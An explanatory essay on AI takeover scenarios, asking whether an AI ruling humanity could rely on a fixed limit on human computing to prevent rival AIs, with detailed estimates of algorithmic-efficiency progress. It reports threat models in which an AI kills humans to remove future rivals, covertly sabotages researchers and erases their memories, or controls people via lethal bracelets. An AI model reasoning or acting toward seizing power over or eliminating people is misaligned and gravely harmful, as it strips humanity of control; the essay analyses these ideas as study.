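# Whether any limit on human computing would stay safe as AI needs less compute

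## Why would an AI that rules humans limit their computers?

In an AI takeover, an artificial intelligence would gain lasting control of the world, and people would lose the ability to overrule it. Writers who take this possibility seriously disagree about whether humanity would survive. If it did, people might live under a *custodian*, an AI that holds power over humans, keeps them alive and guards against competitors. A custodian would face a problem that human rulers never had, because its subjects would already know, at least roughly, how to build something like it. They could build a *rival AI*, one made by people under custody that could threaten the custodian or cause it some loss.

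Building a capable AI takes an enormous amount of computation, so an AI that ruled humans could try to stop them from building a rival by imposing a *compute ceiling*, a limit on how much computing anyone may use. People might keep their phones, hospital records and weather forecasts, but give up the warehouses of specialized chips that companies now use to build AI. However, researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so an amount of computing that is harmless in one decade could be enough to build a rival in the next. If the ruling AI kept lowering the ceiling to match, it might eventually allow only pocket calculators, or no computers at all.

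### The second superintelligence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, set out the motive in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He was answering people who thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might leave humanity alone because it had no particular reason to harm it. His first answer is that the living world holds energy such an AI could use, and that enclosing the sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth as a side effect. He adds that people who have just produced one superintelligence could produce another. He grants that humanity alone might stand no chance against the first, but says the next one "could in principle be a problem".

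From there he goes straight to the AI killing people. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. He explains in a footnote that getting rid of people looks much easier to him than building a surveillance system that catches every attempt at a competing superintelligence while the people being watched try to defeat it.

The post concerns an AI that is wholly indifferent to humans, whereas a custodian has some reason to keep them alive, whether a slight preference, a bargain or something stranger. In a comment beneath the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference either way could decide the outcome. He put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than to 99%. Soares considered an outcome like custody, in which humanity survives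 "shackled forever to a low tech level", and gave it a low probability. His point about people still applies to a custodian. By sparing its humans, it has given up the easy solution in the footnote and has to find some version of the harder one.

Another commenter suggested a middle course, in which the AI destroys human technology but leaves the people alive. The commenter reckoned that eight billion people without technology would not build a rival superintelligence any time soon. But, as the same comment concedes, most of them depend on a global supply chain to stay alive, so the result might be nearly as deadly as killing everyone. An AI that wants living humans would therefore have to either run the farms, clinics and freight itself or set the limit above zero, so that people could keep some of the machines that run them now.

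### A gatekeeper without a ceiling

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes several possible futures with advanced AI. In one, people who want to stay in charge of their own affairs build a superintelligence called the "Gatekeeper", whose only goal is to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It watches for attempts using the least intrusive surveillance it can devise. It might begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If some researchers press on anyway, it tries to discourage them, then to distract them, and finally it sabotages their work, if necessary with nanotechnology that erases their progress from their computers and their memories. Because it has no other goal, it would not step in to prevent great suffering or even human extinction.

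This scheme sets no limit on computers. *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Conn's (2017) summary for the Future of Life Institute, describes a future under the Gatekeeper with many robots of slightly less than human intelligence and many people who have merged with machines, so a great deal of computing must be going on. The Gatekeeper can permit it because Tegmark gives it nearly unlimited technology, enough to follow what each researcher is trying to do and to intervene unnoticed. His "Benevolent Dictator" is a superintelligence that also bans rivals, and it enforces the ban with a bracelet that everyone wears and that can watch, sedate or kill the wearer. In "Reversion", at the far end of his list, humanity prevents superintelligence by returning to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish.

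A compute ceiling falls somewhere between the Gatekeeper and the Amish. It is cruder than watching researchers, but data centers are easier to find than researchers' ideas or intentions. Even without superhuman abilities, the nonprofit institute Epoch AI already tracks the largest AI data centers through satellite images and permit records. If building a rival AI requires a data center, a custodian could forbid data centers and leave people a good deal of privacy. Whether that would be enough depends on how much computing a rival requires.

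### Counting the arithmetic

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Researchers measure the total work in a computation in FLOP. They measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, which means floating-point operations per second. A slow computer that runs for long enough can do as many FLOP as a fast one that runs briefly.

A calculation on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* goes from one to the other. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. Two hundred thousand of them together reach 4 × 10²⁰. In practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Three months is about 8 million seconds, so the total is

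4 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That total is the model's *training compute*, meaning all the arithmetic that went into training it. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and its successor GPT-3, from 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or about 10²⁷. The last column below shows how long a single computer would take to do each total at a steady trillion FLOP/s, roughly the pace of a laptop.

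| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at a trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 60 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10,000 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 10²⁷ | 30 million years |

The cluster of 200,000 chips would get through GPT-2's share in about twelve seconds.

These figures are estimates, and some are rough. When developers give too little detail, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its tables have listed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one place and 2.1 × 10²⁶ in another. Errors of that size would matter a good deal to a company just under a legal limit, but much less in a comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra, whose training compute differs by a factor of half a million.

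The table could also mislead because its numbers go up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That growth reflects how much compute companies chose to use in pursuit of better models. A custodian would care about the least compute needed to reach a *fixed* level of ability, which can fall even as companies use more. For example, matching GPT-3 today would take less than the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP used to train it.

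### Training a model and running one

A model consists of its *weights*, a long list of numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. Training finds those numbers. The computer makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this over a vast body of text. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights to produce an answer without changing them.

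Running a model takes far less compute than training it. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and to produce one token (a word or a piece of one) a computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The laptop that would take 10,000 years to train GPT-3 could therefore generate two or three tokens a second with it, given enough memory to hold the weights. So a limit low enough to make training hopeless may still let people run an already trained model, if a copy of its weights has survived.

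Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that "training compute" covers only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but its development as a whole probably took more. This distinction could be decisive for people under custody, because they would need compute for only one run if they already knew a good recipe, but would also need compute for all the failed attempts if they had to discover it.

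### The argument against any fixed ceiling

With the terms in place, the case against a lasting allowance is short:

1. Building a rival AI takes some minimum amount of compute.
2. That minimum falls as methods improve.
3. The custodian will not accept a serious risk of a rival.
4. So any fixed ceiling eventually becomes unsafe.

A little algebra shows how hard this would press on a custodian. Let M be the minimum today, C the ceiling, and r the factor by which the minimum shrinks each year. The ceiling stays below the minimum for

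log(M / C) / log(r) years.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a rival takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and that the custodian lets nobody use more than 10²¹, about half of what GPT-2 took. The limit is then a millionth of what a rival needs. If that requirement halves every year, the limit stays safe for about twenty years. If it falls tenfold every year, the limit stays safe for six. Making the limit a thousand times stricter adds only ten years in the slower case and three in the faster one, because each extra year of safety requires dividing the limit by two or by ten again.

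The formula assumes that the decline continues forever at the same rate. The numbered argument requires a similar assumption, but its second line is only that the minimum falls. If the minimum eventually levels off at some floor, a limit below that floor stays safe permanently, and the conclusion does not follow. Most of the dispute is probably about whether such a floor exists and whether it is above or below the amount of computing that people would find useful.

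Researchers can only estimate how little computing power an AI would need to threaten one that rules humans, because nobody has built an AI that could do so on a small computer. They can reason from the human brain, which achieves general intelligence with a modest amount of energy, or from what the smallest capable models can already do. They also have to decide what counts as one computer, because a thousand machines that each obey the limit might together exceed it.

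The decline in the compute AI needs is easier to measure. Analysts can compare how much compute models from different years took to reach the same score, and experimenters can retrain small models with old and new methods side by side. The small-scale experiments matter more here than in most debates about AI, because a technique that saves a great deal of compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP may save little in a run of 10¹⁸, and people under a ceiling could do only small runs. It also matters how better methods have been found in the past. If finding them takes large experiments, a ceiling would slow the decline that makes it less effective, although people would still have whatever they had learned before the takeover.

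No one can measure how much risk a custodian would accept. The nearest human precedent is the laws and draft treaties that use training compute as a trigger for scrutiny. Their drafters had to decide how much computing to exempt and what to do as methods improved. Beyond that, there are only arguments about the gap in power between the AI and humans. Christiano's comment counts against the third premise, because he thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity below one in a billion.

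## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

*Software progress* is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. It comes from better algorithms and better data, though many papers call it algorithmic progress, which leaves out the data. In the formula for how long a ceiling stays safe, software progress sets r, the factor by which the compute needed shrinks each year. Most estimates of r for language models are between about 3 and 20, but they rest on so little data that the true figure could be well outside that range.

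### Two ways of measuring software progress

In the simpler method, an analyst picks a score on some test and finds the least training compute any model has used to reach it. Suppose that was 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and 10²² FLOP in 2025. The requirement fell a hundredfold in two years, or tenfold a year. With more models, the analyst plots each new record for low compute against its date, on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of a line through the points gives the rate. Anson Ho, who reviewed the field for Epoch AI in 2026, calls this approach "lines on a graph".

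Measuring the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score requires few assumptions, but the answer depends on the score chosen. In image recognition, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the estimated rate of decline can vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to match the best recent ones, so an analyst who picks a hard target will find that methods have improved enormously.

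The other method uses every model in a data set, not only the record holders. It begins with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it learned from. The usual yardstick is *pretraining loss*, the model's average error in predicting text. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions or to reason through problems.) Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time to a standard scaling law. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is

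L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−u(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−v(Y − Y₀)).

- L is the loss, so lower is better.
- E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable.
- N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- A and B set how much error comes from having a finite model and a finite amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly that error shrinks as N and D grow.
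- Y is the model's publication date, and Y₀ is a reference year.
- u and v are the rates at which the two errors shrink as time passes, even if N and D stay the same.

These numbers give the rate of software progress. A given number of weights becomes more useful at a rate of u/α a year, and a given amount of text at a rate of v/β. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the two rates add together. In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the equation, u is 0.004, α is 0.068, v is 0.036 and β is 0.040, which gives a total of roughly 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore falls by a factor of about 2.6 (e^0.96) each year, and halves in a little under nine months.

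### The historical baseline

Ho and colleagues collected published results for about 400 language models and tested 25 themselves. For 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they had the loss, size, amount of training text and publication date that the equation needs. Loss was measured on two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older body of text called the Penn Treebank. They compared around 90 variants of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and chose one that drops E, which their data could not estimate precisely. Allowing for uncertainty in the fitted numbers, their median estimate was that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall of about 2.7× a year, which later writers usually round to 3×.

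In a check that used lines drawn on a graph, the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months. The halving time was 6.9 months for Gopher, a much stronger model from DeepMind, and 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. These results are roughly in line with the main estimate, but the choice of target model alone changes the halving time by a factor of about 2.5.

Both versions of the study estimate a halving time of about 8 months, but the published version gives a wider range. The preprint's 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, although a 90% interval would normally be narrower than a 95% one. Anson Ho explains in his review for Epoch AI that the team recalculated the interval with updated data.

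A custodian's ceiling set at a millionth of what a rival needs would give about 13 years of safety if the compute needed halves every 8 months. It would last 37 years if the compute halves every 22 months, and just over 3 years if it halves every 2 months.

An innovation's *compute-equivalent gain* is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. For the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7, with a 95% interval of 3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. But they attribute between 60% and 95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and more training text, and the rest to better methods. People under a compute limit would therefore lose the larger source of improvement and have to rely on better methods.

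### Estimates from newer models

The data behind that baseline end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Newer studies use scores on exams and practical tasks, which post-training also improves. A test hard enough for a new model is usually far too hard for an old one, so few tests can be used to compare models released several years apart. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with them.

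On this scale, the training compute needed for a given ability is estimated to fall about 6× a year. The estimate ranges from 2× to 50× depending on which family of models is used to measure the effect of extra compute. A different regression gave 20×. Drawing lines on a graph gave 10×, with individual lines ranging from 2× to 400×.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a still faster decline in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He grouped models released from 2023 to 2025 by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score level, he plotted how the least training compute used to reach it fell over time. The median decline was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. After considering other studies, he settled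 on about 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on the tests. That is a saving of roughly 40× a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Scher notes that it costs more to use. Running it therefore uses up some of the compute saved in training, which people with small computers would notice more than a company would.

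In the comments, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. He first suspected that two unusually inefficient models had inflated the rate. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16× and a weighted average of 44×, and Shah withdrew that part of the criticism. He still thought the estimate was too high, but agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress. Both forecast how much less compute it would take to match one DeepSeek model a year later. Scher predicted 20× less and Shah about 13× less.

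Prices offer a partial check. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on several tests fell by 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers explain some of that. To isolate the effect of better software, they looked at models whose weights anyone can download, since many firms offer these at thin margins, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about 3× a year. This figure covers running a model, not training it, so it applies most directly if copies of trained weights survive under a computing limit.

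*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 8-month halving time from the study of text prediction with the price study's 7½ months and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about 4× a year, which is a halving every 6 months. These similar figures support each other less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things, text prediction and running costs, and the third figure is an executive's guess.

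Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI brings most of this evidence together. The estimates he compares of the yearly fall in compute range from about 1.1× to 300×, including their margins of error. His best guess, counting all training compute, is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He says this guess might change from day to day.

Later work in 2026 has mostly reused these numbers. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3× to 60×. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions a 2025 estimate of about 6× for modern models, but its own figures are lower. It estimates that better chips (1.5×), more spending (2.5×) and better algorithms together produce growth of about 10× a year, which leaves roughly 2.7× for the algorithms. In October, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averaged four earlier estimates and got about 2.5× a year. He gave half the weight to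 the price study, because he wanted to know how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. He gave a sixth to a study of image recognition and a sixth to an estimate that includes only gains equally large at every scale of training. His figure is lower more because he asked a different question than because of any new evidence of a slowdown.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
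| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 tests on one scale | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running models, 2024–2025 | about 3× | 1.5× to 7× |
| Scher | Records for least compute, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× (own view 20×) | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI review | Judgment from published estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

### How wrong the estimates could be

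The ranges are wide partly because there are few models to compare. At one score level in Scher's data, six record-setting models imply that the compute needed falls 30,000× a year. At the next level up, only two models set records, and they imply a fall of 2× a year. In a more extreme case from the review for Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The gap between the two models is more likely due to xAI using more compute than it needed.

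Mistaken estimates of training compute can also distort the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a decline of about 200× a year, until he found that the database had the wrong compute figures for a couple of models. His method is especially sensitive to such errors because it looks for the model trained with the least compute at each capability level. A single model whose compute is underestimated can determine the whole trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect.

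Test scores can also rise faster than real ability. Developers tune models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training text. Shah gave both as reasons to think Scher's rate is too high. Anson Ho agrees that tuning inflates the estimates but doubts that it inflates them by much, since the models have also improved at tasks outside the tests.

The 2024 baseline leaves out the benefits of post-training, so it probably understates total progress. Studies based on test scores include some of those benefits but seldom count the compute used for post-training, because companies publish so little about it. This omission makes progress look faster than it is. Scher thinks the missing compute is below 10% for most of the models he used, although it was much larger for Grok 4.

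Parker Whitfill, an economist, has raised a more basic problem with the statistical method. The equation in the 2024 study treats all labs in a given year as equally skilled, which they plainly are not. If a lab with poor methods uses ten times as much text as a lab with excellent methods, and their models turn out equally good, an analyst who assumes the labs are equally skilled will conclude that the extra text hardly helped. The analyst will then attribute too much of the improvement in models over the years to the passage of time.

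This mistake makes β too small in the equation, and because the rate of progress from data is v/β, progress looks too fast. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 study found a β of about 0.04. Experiments that hold the method fixed and vary only model size and data size put β near 0.37. A first rough correction would therefore divide the rate of progress by nine.

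Taken at face value, that would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and lower r to about 1.12. A ceiling at a millionth of the requirement would then be safe for over a century. Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Whitfill is more cautious about the size of the error. The two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested that the two values are hard to tell apart over the range of model sizes that most of their data come from. The bias could instead make progress look too slow. If the labs with the most text also have the best methods, the equation attributes to text some of the improvement that came from methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% if labs with better methods tended to use more text, or as 93%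 if they tended to use less.

Direct comparisons between models make a rate as low as 1.12× hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Anson Ho calculates a rate of 2× to 5× a year from how MMLU scores rise with compute in similar models. But by 2025 OpenAI also had much stronger models whose output it could have used as training material, and people under custody might not have such models.

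### Better data and stronger teachers

DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If the compute needed for a given ability fell 10× a year, it would have fallen nearly a millionfold in that time. According to the review for Epoch AI, the two models do not look different enough to account for that. Both are transformers, and most of the changes between them are refinements. One possible explanation is that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured gain came from scaling up. Another is that the training data got much better.

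GPT-2 learned from web pages with comparatively little cleaning. Developers now filter out poor text, adjust the mix of subjects and pay experts to write examples. Surge AI, which sells such material, has had revenue of more than a billion dollars. Developers also have models write text for training other models, known as synthetic data. With material like this, a model can learn a skill from far fewer tokens, which saves compute. The 2024 study could not separate the effect of better text from the effect of using the same text better, so its estimate includes both.

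Distillation goes a step further by training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, instead of having it learn everything from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it does not help anyone go beyond the best model they already have.

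A custodian could take advantage of this by destroying the weights of every capable model. People would then have to train a rival without a teacher, so the compute they need would fall more slowly than the rates measured among companies that can learn from one another's models. Destroying the weights might not be enough, because text that models wrote before the takeover could survive on ordinary hard drives, and a compute ceiling wouldn't remove it. If the custodian answered people's questions, they could also train on its replies, which would come from a very strong teacher, though perhaps only in small amounts.

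Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat something another lab has already done. Frontier progress is the gain, from better methods, in the best ability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be quicker because followers can distill the leader's model and copy its methods, and they know in advance that the goal is possible. People under custody would know that a powerful AI is possible, since one would be ruling them, and they might remember some of the methods. But without the leader's outputs, their progress would probably be slower than Scher's 16× to 60×.

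It is hard to say how much slower. The *Rosetta Stone* paper left distilled models out of its main estimate and still found 6× a year, and Ho and colleagues got similar results with those models included. Distillation might matter less than it seems to, or they might have missed many distilled models, since developers often do not disclose how they made their training data.

### Extending the trend to very small computers

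If the requirement starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / r^t.

Suppose a rival AI takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, about three times as much as GPT-3. This figure is only an illustration, since no one knows whether that would be enough. A single H100 chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about half its peak, does 3.15 × 10²² FLOP in a year. For that chip to train the AI in a year, the requirement would have to fall by a factor of 31.7. If it falls threefold each year (r = 3), this takes log(31.7) / log(3), or about 3.1 years.

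The table repeats the calculation for slower machines. The second machine runs at a billion FLOP/s, a thousandth the speed of the laptop in the earlier comparison of GPT models. The third does one operation a second, about as fast as a person pressing the buttons on a calculator.

| Machine running for one year | Total FLOP | Years until it is enough, r = 3 | Years until it is enough, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
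| One H100 | 3.15 × 10²² | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Home computer at 10⁹ FLOP/s | 3.15 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 7.5 |
| One operation a second | 3.15 × 10⁷ | 35 | 16.5 |

Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP, about the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, would add 6.3 years to each figure in the r = 3 column and 3 years to each in the r = 10 column. If the compute needed kept falling at these rates, a custodian that wanted a permanent ceiling would have to confiscate even calculators within a few decades.

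The bottom row is not credible. Its 3.15 × 10⁷ FLOP is about a ten-thousandth of what GPT-3 needs to produce one token (3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP). It would be enough to train a model with a thousand weights on about five thousand tokens, roughly the length of a magazine article. The formula also has no floor, so at r = 10 the requirement falls to one multiplication after 24 years and a tenth of a multiplication a year later.

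The middle row is less absurd, but little evidence supports it. About 80% of the models in the 2024 study whose training compute is known used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, so a year on the home computer would provide less than a tenth of the compute used to train almost any of them. Ho and colleagues were wary of extrapolating even within the period they studied. Applying their rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a total saving of about 22,000×, but no comparison in their data showed a saving of even 10,000×. They warn that recent innovations may do little or nothing for much smaller models, and say they have no compelling evidence that extremely small models could ever match much larger ones. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI also cautions against applying the results to small compute budgets.

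Treating r as constant also assumes that research goes on as before. Progress was measured while AI companies were hiring quickly and training ever larger models, and a ceiling would stop at least the growth in model size. But people permanently limited to small computers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on them, which companies have had less need to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a long-term limit on compute might redirect research in this way.

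The top row is much harder to dismiss because it requires only a thirtyfold saving. Alibaba achieved a tenfold saving between two of its own models in less than eight months. Even if people under custody worked far more slowly, a custodian that set its ceiling only thirty times below the requirement could not rely on that ceiling for long. According to *The Closing Window*, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If such a card ran at a tenth of the speed of an H100, the formula implies that it would reach that point after a single H100 did, about two years later if r = 3 and one year later if r = 10.

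## Do small computers gain as much from better algorithms?

The forecasts for home computers and calculators assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. But experiments suggest that the biggest improvements in language models cut the compute needed by a factor of thousands in the largest runs, and only by a hundred or so in runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. A laptop running at a trillion FLOP/s would finish one of these smaller runs in twelve days. At that size, algorithms have probably improved by about 1.6× a year.

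### Taking the improvements out again

If Ho and colleagues are right that the compute language models need halves about every 8 months, the models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They revised the paper in November 2026, which changed several of its numbers. Hans Gundlach also led the study of falling AI prices.

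They began with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Their test model was a transformer with 3.6 million weights, about a fifty-thousandth the size of GPT-3. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, retuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is high, but it was the lowest that every version could reach.

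| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way of marking each token's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. When the team reverted four components at once to recreate something close to the 2017 transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55× loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. The old transformer's parts worked well together, so testing the replacements one at a time makes each look more important than it was.

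The larger step was from the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. At a loss of 5.3, the whole move from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9×, or 6.28× in the paper's first version. The team took further gains from other studies, about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better text and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these brought the first version's total to about 60×, more than 350 times too small to explain 22,000×.

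### Why a saving can grow with compute

To look for the missing factor, the team trained both designs at a range of sizes. The largest transformer had 29 million weights and about 40 tokens of text per weight, so by the 6 × N × D rule it took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the error that no model could remove, and fitted a power law to the rest:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α.

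Here C is the training compute, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the error shrinks as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, and α is how steeply it falls. The horizontal distance between the two lines at a given loss shows the compute-equivalent gain. The transformer's line is steeper, so this distance grows as compute increases. If the lines were parallel, the transformer would save the same proportion of compute in every run. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Dividing by C gives a gain that grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger.

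The measured gain was 7.9× at around 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29× at around 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The first version gave 6.28× and 26×. The laptop could do the smaller amount of computing in 17 minutes. The larger amount is about what a home computer running at a billion FLOP/s does in a year, so its owner would have gained 29× from the most important change in language models since 2012. Extending the trend lines gives a gain of 77× for the biggest runs of 2017. The first version put the gain at 725× for the biggest runs of 2023.

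Most other improvements showed no such pattern. The lines for the old and new transformers were almost parallel, and so were those for Adam and the simpler training method it replaced.

The second improvement that grew with scale corrected a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any increase in compute to make models larger. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. This advice was wrong partly because the team's experiments were small. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

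Under the old rule, each tenfold increase in compute left a model further short of the training text it needed, so the mistake wasted a larger share of the compute in larger runs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis by a research nonprofit, the old and corrected rules do about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 in the largest runs of 2023 and nearly 10 in those of 2025. A developer limited to 10²⁰ FLOP would have gained little from the correction.

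### The same history at a fixed budget

Based on figures in the paper's first version, the methods used in the largest runs by 2025 were 21,400 times more efficient than an LSTM. The transformer contributed a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction nearly 10, and everything else about 2.5. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total gain was only 155×. That may be too high, since another passage of the paper puts progress at this scale at 20×.

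The yearly rates these totals imply depend on when the progress began. Forethought counts from 2017 to 2025 and gets halving times of about 7 months along the historical path and 13 months at 10¹⁸ FLOP. But researchers could have built the baseline LSTM in 2012. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* dates the 155× to the years from 2012 to 2023, which works out to 1.58× a year, or a halving every 18 months. Over the same eleven years, the first version's total of 6,930× along the historical path works out to 2.23× a year, or a halving about every 10 months.

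A ceiling set at a millionth of the compute a rival needs would last about 17 years if algorithms improved 2.23× a year, and 30 years at 1.58× a year. Even the slower rate comes mostly from the transformer. For 2019 to 2023, after the transformer had arrived, the gain predicted from Gundlach's experiments is only 2.85×, or 1.3× a year. At that rate, the ceiling would last more than 50 years.

The rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains a larger transformer every year and never changes its methods. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year in the paper's example when compared with LSTMs, because transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but it does not rise at all when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Some of the progress that analysts have attributed to a steady flow of new ideas therefore probably came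 from companies using more compute with an old one. Forethought infers that a hard cap on training runs would hold up better than people had thought.

### How the requirement would approach a small computer

The compute needed for a rival could still fall very quickly at first. If a rival takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, it is at the end of the graph where the lines are far apart, so a new design with a steeper line could save an enormous amount of compute. The next such design would save less because it would start from a smaller requirement.

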